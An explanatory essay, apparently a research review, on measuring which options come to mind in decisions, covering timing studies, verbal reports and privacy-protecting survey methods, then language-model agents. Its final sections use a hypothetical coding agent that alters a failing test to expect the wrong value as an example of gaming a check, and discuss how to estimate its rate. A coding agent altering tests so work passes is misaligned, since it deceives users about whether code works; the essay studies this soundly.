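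The labels might explain why moral ratings were faster, because "wrong" and "right" could be easier to apply than "bad" and "good". A second experiment used "bad" and "good" for both questions, and moral ratings were still faster, at 3,188 milliseconds against 3,386. In a third, people switched unpredictably between the two kinds of question, and moral ratings took 3,661 milliseconds against 3,822. Moral ratings were therefore faster in all three experiments, though the difference shrank from 282 milliseconds in the first to 161 in the third.

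These experiments make the selective "no" plausible but don't show that it happens. Van Bavel and colleagues compared moral ratings with personal ones, not with judgments of possibility, and people took more than three seconds over both, about twice as long as they get in a speeded condition. The moral ratings were faster, but they were also more extreme, so people may have made them faster because the answers were clearer, as an accumulation model would predict.

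A researcher could test for the selective "no" with a question that has nothing to do with badness, such as "Would this take less than an hour?" Hijacking a car and hailing a taxi both would. If a deadline raised the number of "no" answers only for the hijacking, people would be reacting to its badness and not to the question. A researcher could also ask "Is this impossible?" An automatic "no" would then mean that the action is possible, so the usual effect of hurrying should shrink or reverse.

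### People who miss the deadline

Dropping people who miss the deadline undoes the random assignment, as does sorting answers by speed. Researchers often drop them on the grounds that a deadline can hardly have affected someone who ignored it.

The best-documented case is a public-goods game in which some players had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least that long. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) found that players under time pressure gave more. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 replication attempts. In these, 65.9% of people in the time-pressure group took longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon.

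| Who is in the analysis | Original study | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | +15.31 points | +10.37 points |

The figures are how much more people gave under time pressure, in percentage points. With everyone included, the effect in the replications disappears.

A difference of about ten points can arise even if the deadline has no effect on how much people give. Suppose that 34 in every 100 people are naturally quick and give 60% of their money, while the other 66 are slow and give 45%. The time-pressure group and the group told to wait would then both give about 50% on average. If the researcher drops the slow people from the time-pressure group because they miss the deadline, its average rises to 60%. Nearly everyone in the other group manages to wait, so its average stays at about 50%.

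Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, objects that including every participant can also distort the estimate. If the deadline affected only the 34.1% who met it, the overall difference would be about a third of the true effect. He calculates that the replications are compatible with a true effect of up to 5.45 points. The correction is fair, but 5.45 is only about half of 10.37, so on this assumption much of the larger figure must still come from which participants were dropped.

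Rand suggests that the on-screen timer in the replications may have cancelled out a real effect among people who answered on time. Latecomers could see that they had missed the deadline and could still change their answer, which may have made them less generous. He admits that he thought of this explanation afterwards. He also shows that the difference among people who answered on time is still 11.8 points after adjusting for measured traits, such as trust and experience with similar games. But the adjustment can't account for unmeasured traits, and Bouwmeester and colleagues' explanation, that selection produced the difference, is simpler.

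The best remedy is a task in which nearly everyone can meet the deadline. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports a version of the game in which the results were very similar with and without the people who missed the deadline. With everyone included, time pressure raised giving by 7.44 points in one condition, though the confidence interval (−0.22 to 15.10) included zero. But a deadline that generous may leave time for reflection. According to *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, ten seconds is already a long time, and players in earlier studies could think for as long as they liked on the instruction screen before the clock started. The same paper reports that time pressure made people less cooperative in a similar game when the time limit applied to the instruction screen.

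In the speeded possibility experiments, late answers are missing from the data. Suppose that 10% of the hurried answers about immoral actions are missing and that 40% of the rest are "impossible". The share of "impossible" answers, counting the missing ones, could then be anywhere from 36% to 46%, depending on what the missing answers would have been. Readers can work out this range if a paper reports how many answers are missing for each kind of action.

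### Where people look

Researchers can also record what people look at while they decide. In the last of their eight studies, Kouchaki and colleagues asked 194 people to make four decisions, such as whether to accept a friend's offer of marijuana. The two options were hidden in boxes on the screen, and people moved the mouse over a box to see what was inside. Before each decision, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they considered the subject a moral issue.

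People paid less attention to the option they later rejected when they found the issue more moral. For each extra point on the morality scale, the odds that a box they opened contained the rejected option were about 10% lower, and this tendency grew as they opened more boxes. The rejected option's share of viewing time also fell by 1.7 percentage points per point, or about 7 across the whole scale. Total viewing time didn't depend on how moral people found the issue. Kouchaki and colleagues conclude that morality affects the decision itself and not only how people describe it afterwards.

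That conclusion is plausible, but strength of preference is a problem here too. Someone who sees marijuana as a moral issue has probably already made up her mind about it, and people with settled opinions, moral or not, have little reason to study the alternative. The boxes may add to the effect. People had to open the box with their chosen option to click on it, so anyone who opened only that box would appear to have ignored the other option. But someone who had read "decline the marijuana" could easily guess what the other box contained, and might think about smoking it without opening that box.

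Mouse and eye movements can therefore show how people divide their attention between options an experimenter has supplied, but they are much less useful for finding out which options came to mind unprompted. If the stranded driver stares at an approaching car, she may be planning to wave it down, hoping it is a taxi, or thinking of hijacking it.

### Checking a timing study

- Did people generate the options themselves, or did the experimenter name them?
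- When did the clock start, and could people think about the problem before that?
- Did the deadline also change answers about ordinary actions, and about actions that were harmless but equally unlikely?
- Were the quick answers simply the easy ones? Ratings of difficulty or strength of preference can help to settle this.
- Could people have been pressing "no" to anything bad? A question unrelated to badness would help to find out.
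- How many people or answers did the researchers drop from each condition, and does the result hold with everyone in the group to which chance assigned them?

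## Separating what came to mind from what people will report

Response times and deadlines can't show whether a driver thought of the hijacking and kept it to herself. To find that out, researchers have to study her report, which can differ from what came to mind. She may forget an option, leave it out because it seems irrelevant, or hide it because it looks bad. She may also add an option that occurred to her only when the researcher asked.

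In the measurement equation, added options raise *f*, and the other three errors lower *r*. It helps to split *r* into the steps that a true report has to pass through:

r = m · k · d

Here *m* is the chance that she remembers the option, *k* is the chance that she then thinks it worth mentioning, and *d* is the chance that she is then willing to disclose it. Suppose these are 70%, 60% and 50% for the hijacking, so that *r* is 21%. A perfect guarantee of secrecy would raise *d* to 100% and double the number of reports, but *r* would still be only 42%, so more than half of the people who thought of hijacking would not report it.

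### When verbal reports can be trusted

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, people who explain why they did something are often applying a general theory about what causes such behaviour, and when they are right, it is because the theory happens to fit.

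Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. In their model, people can report what they are attending to now, which is in short-term memory, and some of what they attended to earlier. If asked for anything else, people have to infer it. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who could predict from a pattern whether he would win on a wheel of fortune, but said he didn't know how the winning and losing patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that didn't match the patterns.

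Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less about option generation than about most things, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats their exchange as typical of the polarised debate over introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows what she is currently attending to, and Ericsson and Simon point out that their own model implies the same. They disagree mainly about processes, such as how someone recalls her mother's maiden name, which she usually can't explain even just after doing it. So a driver's answer to "What came to mind?" deserves more trust than her answer to "Why did a taxi come to mind first?"

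However, researchers usually ask people about thoughts they had a minute earlier. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote an essay against their own opinion and then changed their minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. A driver who has settled on a taxi might likewise remember it as the only option she seriously considered, though this error is less likely after a minute than after a week.

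Some thoughts disappear much faster. According to Ericsson and Simon, a few seconds of repeatedly subtracting seven from a number can erase what a person was holding in short-term memory. They also cite Duncker's observation that people thinking aloud often fail to mention a thought that leads straight to the right action. If the driver saw a car slow down, thought of taking it, and immediately thought of asking for a lift instead, she would probably report only the lift.

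Morris and colleagues' retrospective question follows most of Ericsson and Simon's advice, since it asks about one recent decision and doesn't ask for reasons. But it asks for only one kind of thought, and Ericsson and Simon note that this adds a step, because people must check whether each thought is of that kind. Someone who briefly pictured a hijacking may decide it wasn't really an option and leave it out without trying to hide it.

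In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested such reports by having 24 students solve anagrams, choose between gambles, complete visual patterns and add three-digit numbers in their heads. Depending on the condition, the students thought aloud, worked in silence, or worked in silence and described their thoughts immediately afterwards. The descriptions given afterwards showed substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks, so asking people immediately does not guarantee an accurate report.

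The comparison is weakened by its standard for judging the later descriptions, which was what students said while thinking aloud, because thinking aloud itself changed performance in two of the tasks. It raised accuracy by 20 percentage points for the gambles and lowered it by 14 for the sums, though each figure came from only six students per condition. Remembering three or four dinners is also probably easier than remembering the steps of a sum. Russo and colleagues recommend testing the validity of reports in each task instead of relying on a theory, and this seems right for option generation too.

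One such test would use the driver's second choice. After she has chosen a taxi and listed what came to mind, the researcher says there are no taxis and asks what she would do instead. If the list is a real memory, it should predict her second choice better than a list from another participant who chose a taxi. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a similar comparison for stockbrokers, asking whether a broker's account of his own judgments predicts them better than his account of his neighbour's. Writing an option down might make the driver more likely to choose it, so half the participants should make the second choice before writing the list.

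### Why immoral options are the worst case

All four errors are likely with an immoral option. The driver may reject the hijacking so fast that she hardly remembers it, or think it too useless or too shameful to mention. Telling her to be completely frank may also make her think of crimes that hadn't occurred to her.

She also has good reason to worry about how it looks. Jane Acierno, Clare Kennedy, Fiery Cushman and Jonathan Phillips show in *Inverse option generation* that people infer what others value from the options that come to their minds. Suppose a friend planning dinner for a vegetarian couple says, "maybe pizza, burritos, or penne alfredo", before settling on a stir-fry. Pizza and burritos are common enough to come to anyone's mind, but penne alfredo is less common, so a listener may conclude that the friend particularly likes it. Participants in four studies made such inferences,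 apparently by reasoning backwards from their own understanding of how people generate options. According to the lab's *Latest Works* page, people do this even for options the person didn't choose.

Bayes' rule shows how much an unusual option could cost the speaker. Suppose a listener believes that 5% of people are drawn to violence, and that hijacking would come to mind for 20% of them but only 2% of everyone else. If the driver mentions hijacking, the listener should now think that the chance she is drawn to violence is

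(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 34%

If she mentions a taxi, which nearly everyone thinks of, the figure stays at about 5%. The driver has done nothing wrong in either case, but an honest list has made her look almost seven times as likely to be violent.

The listener may be mistaken. If Mills and Phillips are right that people search along whichever features are relevant, hijacking might come to mind because it is fast, not because the driver likes violence. But what she reports depends on what she expects the listener to think. The studies show that listeners draw such inferences. Speakers plausibly anticipate these inferences and censor their lists, but the studies don't establish that.

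Other research also suggests that people judge thoughts as well as actions. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, describes how people find it outrageous even to think about trading a sacred value, such as honour or justice, for money. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum, in *Moral character evaluation*, report eight studies of how observers use the thoughts they assume someone had while facing a moral dilemma. Observers can take these thoughts into account even though a situation may bring them to mind involuntarily. However, these were moral thoughts, such as "killing innocent people is wrong". Critcher and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that people get credit for resisting selfish temptations. A driver who says "I thought of taking the car, but I couldn't do that to someone" might therefore come across well, at least if the crime is minor.

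What people infer from one option may also depend on what else is on the list. *Who Likes It More?*, a study of consumer choice, found that people think someone who considers only a few options likes each of them more, while someone who considers many likes the whole category more. If this extends to crimes, a driver could make the hijacking look less significant by listing it among ten lawful ideas. Listing four different crimes would look worse, because it would suggest that the driver likes crime in general.

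### Bold ideas or bold answers

Differences in what people are willing to report can look like differences in what they think of. *Risk preferences in option generation* attributes the link between taking risks and reporting risky options to a shared cognitive process. But risk-takers may just be more willing to take the small risk of telling a stranger that they considered something reckless.

Suppose 40% of bold people and 40% of cautious people think of driving the broken car down the hard shoulder. If 75% of the bold people who think of it write it down, and 50% of the cautious ones do, then 30% of bold people and 20% of cautious people report it, even though both groups thought of it equally often.

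Participants also rated the riskiness of their own options, and bold people may rate risk differently from cautious people. If bold people see less danger in the same action, the lists could differ more in risk than the ratings suggest. Independent raters would remove this problem but not any difference in candour. The published abstract mentions no measure of willingness to report, so bold people may think of more risky options or may just be more willing to report them. A follow-up could vary how private the answers are. If bold people list more risky options mainly because they are less embarrassed, the gap should shrink when nobody can link a list to its author.

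### Making it easier to be frank

The simplest remedy is to tell participants they may include options they rejected, as Morris and colleagues did. This is easy to do and may help some people who were embarrassed, but the wording can create false reports, because an instruction such as "Include anything illegal you thought of" makes some people think of crimes for the first time. A researcher could ask participants to mark any option that occurred to them only while they were writing, though this relies on the same memory and honesty as the original question.

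Details help to separate memories from inventions. Ericsson and Simon point out that when people simply agree that they used subgoals to solve a problem, their agreement is weak evidence that they did. An immediate description of particular subgoals that fit the rest of what they did is much harder to explain without a real memory. Similarly, "I thought of grabbing the keys when the red car slowed down" is better evidence that the option came to mind than a tick beside "hijack a car". But asking for such details also makes the question more embarrassing to answer.

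Anonymity makes people less embarrassed to report their thoughts, but it doesn't help them remember those thoughts. It may also encourage joke answers, since nobody can question the people who give them. Writing may itself inhibit people, although researchers sometimes assume that typing an anonymous list is the least inhibiting way to report thoughts. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Silveira (1972) in which written and spoken responses to a creativity test differed markedly in number and character, and which linked writing to evaluation and censorship. Speaking to an interviewer means having an audience again, so a private recording might be a reasonable compromise.

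Paying people for each option they report can get them to share ideas they would otherwise withhold, but it equally rewards ideas they make up to get paid. A payment that doubled *r* and also raised *f* from 1% to 10% would do more harm than good for a thought that only 3% of people had.

A researcher can also ask what other people would think of in the driver's position. This lets participants mention hijacking without confessing anything. But their answers may reflect a theory about other people. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often offer such theories even about themselves. Suppose 4% of participants say that they thought of hijacking and 30% say that others would. Participants could be concealing their own thoughts, or they could have a low opinion of other drivers. Phillips has suggested that people may even have a separate system for anticipating bad behaviour by others.

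Tetlock reports that people often accept trade-offs they had found outrageous after someone reframes those trade-offs as routine or tragic. An experimenter could similarly present such thoughts as routine by telling participants that in an emergency people commonly think of things they would never do. She would have to say this after they choose, because saying it earlier might change which options come to mind.

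### Randomized response

A survey technique lets someone answer "yes" without revealing anything definite about herself. The driver first chooses what to do. The researcher then asks, "Before you chose, did you think of taking somebody's car by force?" and has her roll a die that nobody else can see. She must say "yes" if it lands on 1, say "no" if it lands on 6, and otherwise tell the truth.

Let π be the share of people whose honest answer is "yes". One-sixth of participants say "yes" because of the die, and two-thirds answer honestly, so

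P(yes) = 1/6 + (4/6)π

If 28% of participants say "yes",

π = (0.28 − 0.167) / 0.667 ≈ 17%

The researcher learns that about 17% of people had this thought, without knowing which ones, but the estimate is less precise than one from honest answers to a direct question. With 1,000 participants, the 95% interval around 17% is about 4 points either way, compared with 2 for the direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 3,200 people.

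The protection is also incomplete. In this example, about half of the people who say "yes" thought of the hijacking, compared with only 4% of those who say "no". Someone who understands this has a reason to say "no" even when the die tells her to say "yes". If 10% of people, whatever their true answer, always say "no", the share of "yes" answers falls from 28% to 25.2% and the estimate falls from 17% to about 13%.

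Careless participants cause the opposite error. Suppose nobody thought of hijacking, but 10% of participants ignore the instructions and answer at random. The share of "yes" answers will be 0.90 × 1/6 + 0.10 × 1/2 = 20%, and the formula will give an estimate of 5% for the share who thought of it. An error of this size matters a lot for immoral options, because the true share may be no higher than 5%.

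### List experiments

A list experiment hides the answer in a total. One randomly chosen group sees four ordinary options, such as calling a taxi and phoning a friend, and says how many of them came to mind before the choice, without saying which. Another group sees the same four options plus hijacking a car. If the first group's average is 2.10 and the second group's is 2.28, the estimate is

2.28 − 2.10 = 0.18, or 18%

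Nobody has to roll a die or follow complicated rules. But the ordinary options add a great deal of noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in both, the standard error of the difference is

√(1²/500 + 1²/500) ≈ 0.063

and the 95% interval is about 12 points either way. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 6% to 30%. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 8,500 people per group.

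A participant who thought of all four ordinary options and the hijacking has to answer "five", which reveals that she thought of the hijacking, so the researcher should include at least one ordinary option that hardly anyone will have thought of. People may also count less carefully when a list is longer, which would affect one group more than the other. Adding a dull fifth option to the first group's list, such as phoning a distant embassy, would make the two lists equally long.

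### How the techniques perform against known answers

Researchers can test these techniques properly only if they know the true figure. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, compared survey answers with the official result of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. Direct questions underestimated the share who had voted against the measure. A list experiment and randomized response both came closer, especially randomized response.

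A matching total can hide errors that cancel out, however, because some people may deny what they did while others admit to what they didn't do. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More Is Not Always Better*, checked for both errors by asking people whether they had cheated in online dice games and comparing their answers with actual cheating. None of the randomized response methods they tested beat a direct question. One newer method, the crosswise model, reduced false denials but increased the number of honest players who appeared to have cheated.

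Kuhn and Vivyan (2022) found a similar problem with list experiments in *The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*. They asked about voting in two countries where they could check whether people had voted. The list experiments produced enough accidental errors that direct questions were more accurate overall, even though some people lied when asked directly.

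For studying rare thoughts, these failures matter more than the encouraging Mississippi result. Votes and dice games leave a record, and people usually know what they did, but someone asked whether hijacking crossed her mind may be unsure. Both techniques also name hijacking in the question, so she may mistake a thought the question prompted for one she had earlier. The techniques can make people less likely to hide options that look bad, but they don't help people remember what they thought, and they may increase false reports.

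### Tests that need no report

A researcher could try to detect the thought without asking about it. In a lexical decision task, people see strings of letters and press a button to say whether each is a real word. They usually recognise a word faster if they have recently thought about something connected with it. If people who had just made the airport decision recognised "hijack" unusually quickly, this might mean that hijacking had come to mind. Alternatively, the researcher could ask them to fill in the missing letters in "h _ j _ c k", or in fragments that could form several words, some of them related to crime.

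Such tests make it harder for people to hide what came to mind, but they also detect ideas that people never considered as options. A driver might recognise "hijack" quickly because she had feared being hijacked herself, or because the words "car" and "airport" in the story made her think of it. One comparison group should therefore read the same story without having to decide anything. Even if the decision group were faster, the researcher would know only that deciding had brought the idea closer to mind, because some ideas may become easier to recognise without ever reaching a person's attention.

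The differences in speed are also likely to be small compared with the variation between people and between words. An average over many participants may show that one group had hijacking in mind more than another did, but not what percentage of people had it in mind or which ones. The first test word can also bring related ideas to mind, which makes responses to later words harder to interpret. These tests are most useful for checking the direction of a result obtained in another way.

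### A design for the airport story

An experimenter can vary the pressure on people's reports without affecting what they think of. Everyone reads the airport story, has 30 seconds to decide silently, and submits a choice. The computer then assigns each person to a public or a private report. In the public condition, the list carries the participant's name, and an interviewer will read it and discuss it with the participant by video. In the private condition, the list is anonymous and there is no interview. Since nobody knew about the conditions while deciding, *c* should differ between the groups only by chance.

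The two reports must differ only in privacy. Both groups type their lists after the same delay, see the same eight optional spaces, and are told they may include options they rejected. If the private group also got friendlier instructions, the experimenter couldn't tell whether privacy or the wording had caused a difference in the lists.

Privacy might change nothing because people rarely thought of hijacking, or because they thought of it but forgot it or considered it irrelevant. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs to estimate *r*. She could show a random half of participants some suggestions from earlier participants, including hijacking, just before they decide. Nearly everyone in this half should then have hijacking in mind, so the share who report it is roughly *r*. Assuming for now that *f* is zero, she can estimate *c* by dividing the share who report hijacking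 without the suggestion by the share who report it with the suggestion.

| What happened | Reports without the suggestion (public, private) | Reports with the suggestion (public, private) | Estimate of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hid it | 4%, 12% | 20%, 60% | 20% |
| It rarely came to mind | 4%, 4% | 80%, 80% | 5% |
| People forgot it or thought it irrelevant | 4%, 4% | 20%, 20% | 20% |

The figures are hypothetical. With 500 people per group, the 95% interval for the 8-point rise from 4% to 12% would be about 3 points either way, so it would exclude zero.

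The estimates of *c* assume that people report a suggested hijacking as readily as one they thought of themselves. They may report a suggested one more readily, because they can blame whoever suggested it. If *r* were half as large for their own ideas, *c* would be twice the value in the table. People could also remember a suggestion better than a passing thought, which would also make the estimates of *c* too low.

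Privacy might also lead people to invent hijackings for fun, so the experimenter should count reports of levitation and selling the car as well. If reports of levitation rise as steeply as reports of hijacking, people are probably joking or care less about being useful. A rise only in reports of hijacking, among people who had not seen the suggestion, would favour the explanation that people think of hijacking but withhold it over the explanation that they don't think of it. If the rate stayed at 4%, that would favour the second explanation only if people who had seen the suggestion were willing to report hijacking.

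## Sampling plans from a language-model agent

A researcher can ask the stranded driver only once what came to mind, because she will remember the question. With a language-model agent, the researcher can restart the same situation ten thousand times, and the agent has no memory of earlier runs. This solves some of the problems with human studies but creates others, starting with what it means for a plan to "come to mind" in a model.

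The example from here on is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. A program that counts the nights in a hotel booking fails an automatic test because it counts one night too many. The user tells the agent to make the test pass. The agent could fix the code, ask for help, report failure, or change the test to expect the wrong number. Changing the test is like hijacking a car to reach the airport, since it achieves the stated goal in a way the user would almost never want.

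### Four senses of "consider"

A claim that the agent considered altering the test could mean any of four things.

| Sense | What it means for altering the test | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The agent had a non-negligible chance of doing it | Repeated runs or token probabilities |
| Output | The agent did it or named it in an answer | Read the answer and the changed files |
| Written reasoning | The agent's reasoning trace mentions it | Read the trace |
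| Internal representation | The network's activity encoded the plan, though no text mentions it | Measure the activity |

An agent that writes "I could change the expected value, but the test is right" and then fixes the code has considered altering the test in its written reasoning. An agent with a 1% chance of altering the test in any single run has considered that plan in the probability sense, even though it will usually leave the test alone.

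"Non-negligible" needs a numerical threshold, because a language model gives almost any text some probability, including a plan to delete every booking. The right threshold depends on how much people use the agent. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent alters a test when fixing a bug hardly matters to someone with one bug, but a company with a million bugs would end up with about 100 altered tests.

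A listing task measures the output sense. If the agent lists "change the test" when asked for options, it can produce that plan on request. The list doesn't show how likely the agent is to change a test while repairing a program, or whether the plan would appear in its reasoning or internal activity at that point. The closest match to a person's consideration set is probably the set of plans in the trace, including rejected ones, although a trace may omit things that influenced the action.

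### Running the same situation again

Running a model repeatedly shows whether its answer is fixed or varies. Bear and colleagues couldn't tell this about people because they had only one number from each person. The researcher can also change one word of the instruction, or save a run just after the agent sees the failing test and continue from that point a thousand times.

The runs must be separate. An agent that keeps notes between sessions, or finds a test that an earlier run edited, isn't starting afresh, so the researcher has to clear the conversation and restore the files before each run.

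If the agent alters the test in 40 of 10,000 runs, the estimated rate is 0.4%, give or take 0.12 percentage points. If it never does, by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 300 cases in a million. These figures describe one model with one prompt and one set of settings, so they don't capture differences between individuals, as a sample of 10,000 drivers would.

### Scoring a plan directly

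A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A researcher who can read these probabilities can score a plan that the model never produces. The probability of a piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(text) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose the four tokens of "Update the expected value" have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 at the point where the agent states its plan. Their product is 0.0018, so the agent would write this sentence about twice in a thousand runs. The researcher needs only one calculation to find this out.

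An agent can state the same plan in different ways, such as "Change the assertion" or "Correct the test". If there are 50 wordings and each has a probability of 0.1%, the plan has a probability of 5%, even though each wording is very unlikely. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings a researcher can think of gives only a minimum for the plan's probability. Longer wordings also tend to be less probable, so comparing "ask for help" with a ten-word description of altering the test would be unfair.

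Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, faced this problem when they measured how often models give dangerous instructions. Scoring one exact sentence took little compute but missed the same instructions in a different word order. In a smaller experiment, they therefore sampled 100 and sometimes 500 outputs per prompt and counted those with a telltale keyword. For the coding agent, "test" would be a useless keyword because nearly every run contains it, so the changed files are a better guide.

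Another solution is to name the plans and score only their labels. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with decisions in games. They stopped the prompt just before a decision word such as "accept" or "reject" and divided each word's probability by the total for all the decision words. They also excluded comparisons in which either model gave the decision words less than 80% of the probability on average. Without such a check, dividing can greatly inflate a small probability. If the labels for the four coding plans have a total probability of 5%, and the label for altering the test has 1%, dividing turns that 1% into 20%, although the model would nearly always have written something other than a label. Naming the plans also gives the model the options, as a possibility judgment does.

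If the agent reasons before it acts, its chance of altering the test depends on the reasoning it has just written. The researcher can sample many reasoning traces, compute the chance of altering the test after each one, and take the average. Suppose the chance is 0.01% after 495 of 500 traces and 60% after the other five. The average is about 0.6%, nearly all of it from those five traces. Scoring the action without any reasoning would instead measure how likely the agent is to alter the test when it acts without reasoning first.

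Some services also show only the most likely tokens. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) read the 20 most likely tokens for OpenAI's gpt-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. A researcher with the same access couldn't score a plan whose first token ranked 21st.

### Temperature and wording

Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to e^(zᵢ/T). Suppose the agent's next token will commit it either to fixing the code or to altering the test, and that fixing the code scores 7 points higher.

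| Temperature | Chance of altering the test |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2 | 1 in 34 |

At temperature zero the model always picks the top-scoring token, so it would never choose a lower-scoring option such as altering the test. The same model can produce different rates at different temperatures, so a rate means very little without its temperature. The right temperature for predicting what a deployed agent will do is the one it will run at.

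The prompt's wording also matters. "Make the failing test pass" and "Fix the bug that this test detects" describe the same job, but only the second rules out altering the test. Jang and colleagues found that, in opinion surveys, reordering the answer options and rephrasing the question made a model's answers much more varied, while changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect. A study of the coding agent therefore needs several rewordings of the prompt, not copies that differ only in spacing.

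### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Repeated runs of an instruction-tuned model, which has been further trained to follow instructions, may well miss some of the options it could produce. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1, and it answered 42 in 78% of them. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

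They also asked the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected which answer it gave, but the model didn't vary its answers to match the percentages.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability that is in the wrong place. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.3 for the model that always answered A. Across five such tasks, the distance averaged 0.52 when each draw came from a separate call and 0.03 when a single call asked for a list of example draws or for the probabilities themselves. Asking the model to reason step by step before each draw reduced the distance only to 0.43.

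The prompt already stated the distribution, so a model could describe it by repeating it, which makes the contrast less surprising. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to know how people answer. Its descriptions of the distribution were off by 0.22, but the answers it gave when playing 100 different respondents in separate calls were off by 0.46. The researchers also repeated some combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, and in 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time.

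Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some tasks the top answer scored more than 14 points above the next one. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70/30 split between the two would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

Further training seems to make this worse. In three families of small models, the average distance was about 0.2 for the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned versions. In a fourth family, the distance rose at every stage of post-training. Base models weren't reliable either. These matched comparisons were possible only with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

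If the coding agent fixes the code in every run, the narrow sample accurately reflects what it does. The sample doesn't show that the agent has no other plans available, since the same model might list "change the test" if asked. Inferring a model's behavior from its answers is just as risky. A model that can describe how survey respondents answer may not be able to say how often it alters tests itself, and Jang and colleagues didn't test that.

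Reasoning may narrow the answers further. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, suggests that a reasoning trace commits the model to a single justification. Runs without reasoning may therefore show more kinds of plan than the deployed agent would carry out.

### Whether samples lean towards the ideal

Bear and colleagues found that the first number to come to people's minds depends on what is good as well as what is common. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues tested the same idea on language models in *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), later published in final form as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025). They call sampling part descriptive and part prescriptive, meaning that a model's answers reflect both what is statistically normal and what the model treats as ideal.

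Their main experiment copies the one about flubbing. The researchers gave GPT-4 100 people's hours of "glubbing", each with a health grade, and asked for the first number that came to mind. The hours came from the same distribution in every version, with a mean of 45. Over 100 runs of each version, the answers averaged 46.7 when more glubbing was healthier, 36.5 when less was healthier and 44.95 in a control version. Since the distribution didn't change, the grades probably caused the differences. The average moved much further down than up, which the theory doesn't obviously predict.

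Sivaprasad and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 500 real quantities, such as hours of television a day. In separate prompts, they asked for the average number, the ideal number and simply the number. Ten quantities produced no usable answers, and for 46 the average and the ideal were the same. For 304 of the other 444, GPT-4's answer to the last prompt was on the ideal side of the average it gave, compared with 222 expected by chance.

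Their 2024 version shows how such a count can go wrong. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the first number that came to mind for each of 36 usable quantities, and it gave a number around 3 for most of them, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. Its answer was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of the 36, which the researchers took as evidence of a bias. But a program that always answered 3 would have scored 26. Almost any small number would have counted as leaning towards the ideal, because the average was usually above 3 and the ideal was usually below the average.

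The final version dropped the request for a first number, but a related problem may remain. In the 2024 list, the ideal was below the average for 30 of the 36 quantities. Many everyday quantities also have a few very high values that raise the average above the typical value. A model that gave the typical value would often fall on the same side of the average as the ideal, even if the ideal had no influence on its answer. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem, so it is better evidence.

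Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the lean towards the ideal but not to create it. In all five pairs of Llama models, the tuned version landed on the ideal side more often than the base version, for example 77.7% against 72.6% for the largest Llama 3 model. Four of the five base models also leaned that way more than chance would explain. A summary of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), adds that prompts meant to remove the bias left some of it in place.

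The size of the lean for each quantity did not correlate with the human results (−0.02), so the models' ideals may differ from people's. But the researchers divide each lean by the distance between the average and the ideal, so a few quantities where the two nearly coincide could produce very large values that hide a real correlation.

If the theory extends to plans, a coding agent should alter tests less often than programmers do in the text it learned from. None of these experiments tested that, because they collected numbers rather than actions. A researcher could adapt the glubbing design by giving the agent a log of 100 past repairs, half by one harmless method and half by another, with one method chosen at random to receive good grades. If the agent then favoured the well-graded method without being asked to, the theory would apply to at least one kind of plan.

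### Predicting what people do and what they should do

Shapira and colleagues studied a different effect of training. They compared 120 base models with their aligned versions, which had been trained further to follow instructions and produce responses that people approve of. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

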